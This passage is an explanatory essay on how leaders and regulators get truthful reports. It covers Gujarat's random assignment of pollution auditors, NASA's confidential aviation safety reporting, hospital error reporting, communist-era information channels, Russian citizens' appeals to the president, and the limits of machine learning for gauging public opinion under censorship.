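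Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in more than 70 per cent when pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

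This remedy kept working even though the board used the reports to punish plants. The plants had strong reason to want a false report, but they could no longer dismiss the auditor or set his pay. The auditor lost nothing by reporting a violation, but could lose up to 17,500 rupees per audit if his report was inaccurate. A plant could still bribe him or the engineers, and Duflo and colleagues warn that such collusion might develop over a period longer than two years. Under both systems, about three in ten plants submitted no audit, and the worst polluters may have been among them.

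In 2015 the board began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so neither its officials nor the auditors choose the assignments. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the researchers' own network, describes the expansion but gives no figures on audit accuracy since then.

India's environment ministry issued national audit rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random. The rules bar auditors from any project where they have worked as consultants, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, as long as the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. Two law students criticise this provision in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit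 Rules, 2025*, and point out that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. A plant that cannot choose its auditor might try to influence the officer instead, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

Auditors can measure smoke, but often only the people involved know about an error such as a pilot mishearing an instruction. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had been unsure how low their clearance allowed them to fly. United Airlines had already told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, that clearances worded this way confused its own crews. Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA "didn't know what to do with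 the information".

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but Connell says it received no reports in six months. Pilots distrusted the FAA, which would read their reports and could also fine them or suspend their licences. They also had a bad precedent in an earlier scheme, which Eisenbraun (1980) describes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. From 1968 the FAA collected reports of near-collisions and promised immunity to the people who sent them. It revoked the promise after about a year, the number of reports fell dramatically, and by 1971 it had abandoned the scheme.

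In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over receiving and analysing the reports. It received 1,464 in the first three months, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. Eisenbraun repeats testimony that reports rose about tenfold under NASA. That conflicts with Connell's statement that there had been none before, but the rise was clearly large.

According to Eisenbraun, the FAA had already decided in 1975 to waive punishment for people who reported, so its promise was apparently not enough. Moving the reports to NASA meant that the FAA would not learn the reporters' names. This may not be the only reason the second programme did better, though, because pilots' and air traffic controllers' organisations had opposed the first programme and agreed to recommend the second.

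NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the sender with questions. They then return the part of the form that bears the sender's name and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report against anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation it learns of in another way, such as from an air traffic controller. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and the incident must not show that he is unfit to fly.

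These terms reverse the depot manager's calculation. Suppose a suspension would be a loss of 30 to a pilot, and the FAA has a one in ten chance of learning about his mistake. If he keeps quiet, his average loss is 3. If he reports it, he loses nothing, because the FAA can't use the report against him and will waive the suspension if it finds out by other means. Better detection therefore gives him more reason to report, as long as it doesn't rely on the reports themselves.

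At first, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this protection. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA completed 324. He also said one airline gave its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them in time. The two sides compromised by protecting only people who could prove they had filed a report themselves.

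Pilots' groups had warned that people would stop sending reports if Bond removed the immunity. The compromise did not cause a lasting fall in reports, and NASA received 94,302 in 2017. But aviation had also grown, so nobody can tell from this total how many reports the narrower protection discouraged. Connell says about 42 per cent of reports involve no infraction, and the people who send those have little need of immunity.

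Some reports have led the FAA to remove dangers. A pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night reported that a controller had assigned him an altitude of 3,500 feet and then directed him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the warning. But such examples don't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Much of Eisenbraun's evidence comes from congressional testimony by groups whose members benefited from immunity. Bond, who wanted more power to punish, said the reports told the FAA almost nothing new. He also complained that the FAA couldn't verify them. That is partly because the reports are anonymous, and once NASA has deleted the names, nobody can go back and ask another question.

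### When more reported errors are good news

Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how common a danger is. If twice as many pilots report confusing instructions, controllers may be giving more of them, or pilots may have become more willing to report them.

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors. She concluded that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

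Counts of reported errors can be misleading. If one hospital unit makes 10 errors and reports 8 of them, while another makes 20 and reports 5, a director who sees only the reports will think the first unit is more dangerous, even though it makes half as many errors.

Edmondson's observations of the units support this reading. In one of the more punitive units, a nurse who had made a mistake said people treated her like a naughty "two-year-old". Managers of the more open units talked with staff about their own mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) adds that such differences appeared between units of the same hospital, so a policy set at the top may not be enough to make people feel safe. But eight units are too few to rule out other explanations. The units with popular managers may really have made more mistakes, for instance because their patients were sicker and needed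 more drugs.

If the hospital punished the units with the most reported errors, it would first punish those that report most openly. Their staff would learn to report less, and the drop in reported errors would look like an improvement. Phoenix's director faced a similar problem when her clerks worked through the waiting list faster and her hospital's score fell. Similarly, recorded pollution in China jumped once automatic monitors sent their readings directly to the central government.

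To interpret a rise in bad news, those in command need a second figure that the people reporting cannot easily change. A hospital could have a pharmacist check a random sample of patients' charts in every unit for errors. If reports rise while the errors in the sample stay the same, staff have become more willing to report. The hospital can then use the reports to learn how mistakes happen and the sample to judge which units make the most.

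### Party, police and internal journalism

Communist governments tried to solve the problem by collecting the same kind of information through several channels. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov uses archives from Bulgaria, East Germany and China to describe how party officials, the secret police and journalists reported separately on the public's mood. The journalists wrote restricted bulletins for the leadership, with news that their agencies withheld from the public. Leaders also studied the complaints that citizens sent in.

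A second channel helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the local party hides four out of five failures and the secret police also miss four out of five. If the two sets of omissions are unrelated, 64 per cent of failures escape both, so the ruler hears of 36 per cent instead of 20. If the police chief agrees with the party secretary on what to leave out, the second channel adds nothing. Soviet factory managers similarly protected their false figures by including customers and local party officials in the scheme.

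Dimitrov distinguishes information that the state gathers without people's consent from information that they volunteer. Secret police can report conversations that the speakers would never have repeated to an official. But once people know that informers are listening, they speak more carefully, and the police have to work harder to learn less. Complaints don't require spying, but people will sign them only if they expect help rather than punishment. Bulgarians sent fewer complaints towards the end of communist rule. Dimitrov takes this as a sign that they had lost confidence in the government, though a leader could have mistaken it for contentment.

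### Seeing for oneself

A ruler who distrusts every report can go and look, or send someone he trusts. Napoleon sent his own officers to report on particular units or places, in addition to his commanders' regular reports. The military historian Martin van Creveld calls this a "directed telescope" in *Command in War* (1985). These observers bypass the levels where reports lose detail, and they can look into questions the commander has only just thought of.

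However, the people a leader visits can prepare. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in his memoirs that in 1958 officials had rice plants moved from distant fields to line the route of Mao's train, so that the crop looked miraculously thick. A tour like this can do more harm than a false report, because the ruler believes he has checked the facts himself.

Unannounced visits reduce the problem. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day, but the engineers who repeated the readings arrived unannounced. A head of state can rarely travel without warning. The bodyguards Mao sent to their home villages during the famine had a different advantage, since they presumably knew people there who would talk more freely to them than to a stranger from Beijing.

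Personal observers may also become less useful as they become more powerful. If officers lose their commands because of what an observer writes, other officers will flatter him, hide things from him or try to have him replaced. The observer also has reason to please the ruler, because he owes his position entirely to him. Saddam Hussein's personal secretary and Saddam's son Qusay reached him without going through the army, and both helped to keep bad news from him.

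### Letters to the Russian president

Russians can write to the president's office about anything from a broken heating pipe to an unpaid benefit, but they have to give their names. The political scientist Hannah Chapman used the office's monthly summaries of about 1.7 million appeals from 2017 to 2023 to see whether people kept writing during four crises, according to Stanford's *The Information Paradox* (2026), a report on her seminar.

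| Crisis | Effect on daily life | Repression | Appeals about the crisis | Everyday appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension reform, 2018 | Gradual | Low | Rose modestly | Normal |
| Covid-19 pandemic | Immediate | Low | Rose significantly | Stable |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Distant for many at first | High | Stayed relatively low | Fell |
| Mobilisation, September 2022 | Immediate | High | Rose dramatically | Stayed low |

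After President Vladimir Putin announced the mobilisation, hundreds of thousands of men faced conscription, and about 42 per cent of appeals concerned military matters. Chapman argues that people accept the risk of writing when they urgently need help, but are more likely to keep quiet about smaller problems. The president's office could therefore hear a great deal about conscription and less about heating and hospitals.

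Everyday appeals fell in 2022 but held steady during the pandemic, which was also urgent, so the decline seems to follow repression rather than urgency. The evidence for this is weak, because the invasion and the mobilisation seven months later took place under the same censorship laws and so amount to a single episode of high repression. People may also have thought it pointless to write about a broken pipe during a war.

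Few of the people who did appeal complained about the national government. De Vogel (2023), in *The Evolving Concerns of Russians After the Invasion of Ukraine*, analysed the same office's data for 2021 and 2022. In October 2022, 22 per cent of appeals were complaints about regional and local authorities and only 3.6 per cent concerned the activities of federal ones, according to a summary of her work by Re: Russia (2023). De Vogel thinks that the writers were loyal citizens who sought the president's protection and sincerely blamed regional officials for mismanaging the mobilisation. Some may have been sincere, but anyone who blamed Putin had good reason not to say so in a signed letter to his office. He can learn from the appeals which governors are failing, but they are much weaker evidence of what people think of him.

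This gives the channel some protection when it is used to punish officials. A ruler who dismisses a governor because of citizens' letters encourages people in other regions to write, as long as the governors can't find out who complained. People become less willing to write if the president's office forwards a complaint to the official it is about, or if the police begin to visit people who write about the war.

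Officials also have to take the letters seriously. Jamestown's *Ever More Russians Write Putin Complaining About Impact of War in Ukraine* cites a source who told the news outlet Important Stories that officials act on fewer than 2 per cent of them and that Kremlin aides regard the people who write them as harmless. The aides may be right, but much of the letters' value lies in the information they contain, and a man who would never join a protest can still know that his town has no heating.

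### Reading the population by machine

Rulers can now try to learn what people think without asking them, by using software to analyse their messages, purchases and movements. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that this could leave autocrats more deluded than before. Machine-learning systems find patterns in the data they receive, so if citizens censor themselves and officials falsify figures, the systems will learn those distortions. Their results may then confirm what the ruler already believes and look more objective than a courtier's flattery.

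A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that 40 of every 100 citizens are unhappy with the government, but 30 of those 40 post praise online. A program that classifies every post correctly will report that 10 per cent are unhappy. If it reads a million posts instead of a thousand, it will produce the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error. The ruler can't correct for the false praise, because the posts don't show how many unhappy citizens are pretending.

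Eddie Yang, also a political scientist, tested part of the argument with Chinese data in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*. He found that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI identified posts that the government would want to censor. Censors had removed many of the examples it needed to learn from, and people had been too afraid to write others. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem.

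Yang's test concerns censorship, a narrower task than judging whether a policy works or a ruler is popular. More capable models may also be better at recognising irony and coded language, but they still need some evidence of what people think. A citizen who praises the government in public and says nothing in private provides very little.

Software can be much more useful when its data don't depend on what people are willing to say. The neural network that estimated air pollution in Chinese cities used satellite images and weather records, which are not affected by local officials' fear. A government could also estimate harvests from satellite images, though it would still need honest measurements from some fields to check the estimates. Electricity use and phone records are only partly independent, because people and officials can alter them once they know the government uses them to judge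 loyalty or performance.

Yang also found that data from freer societies could make the AI better at censoring. People outside the reach of Chinese censors discuss forbidden subjects openly, and a model can learn from what they write. This data may help a government recognise criticism, but it can't show how many of its citizens silently agree with that criticism.
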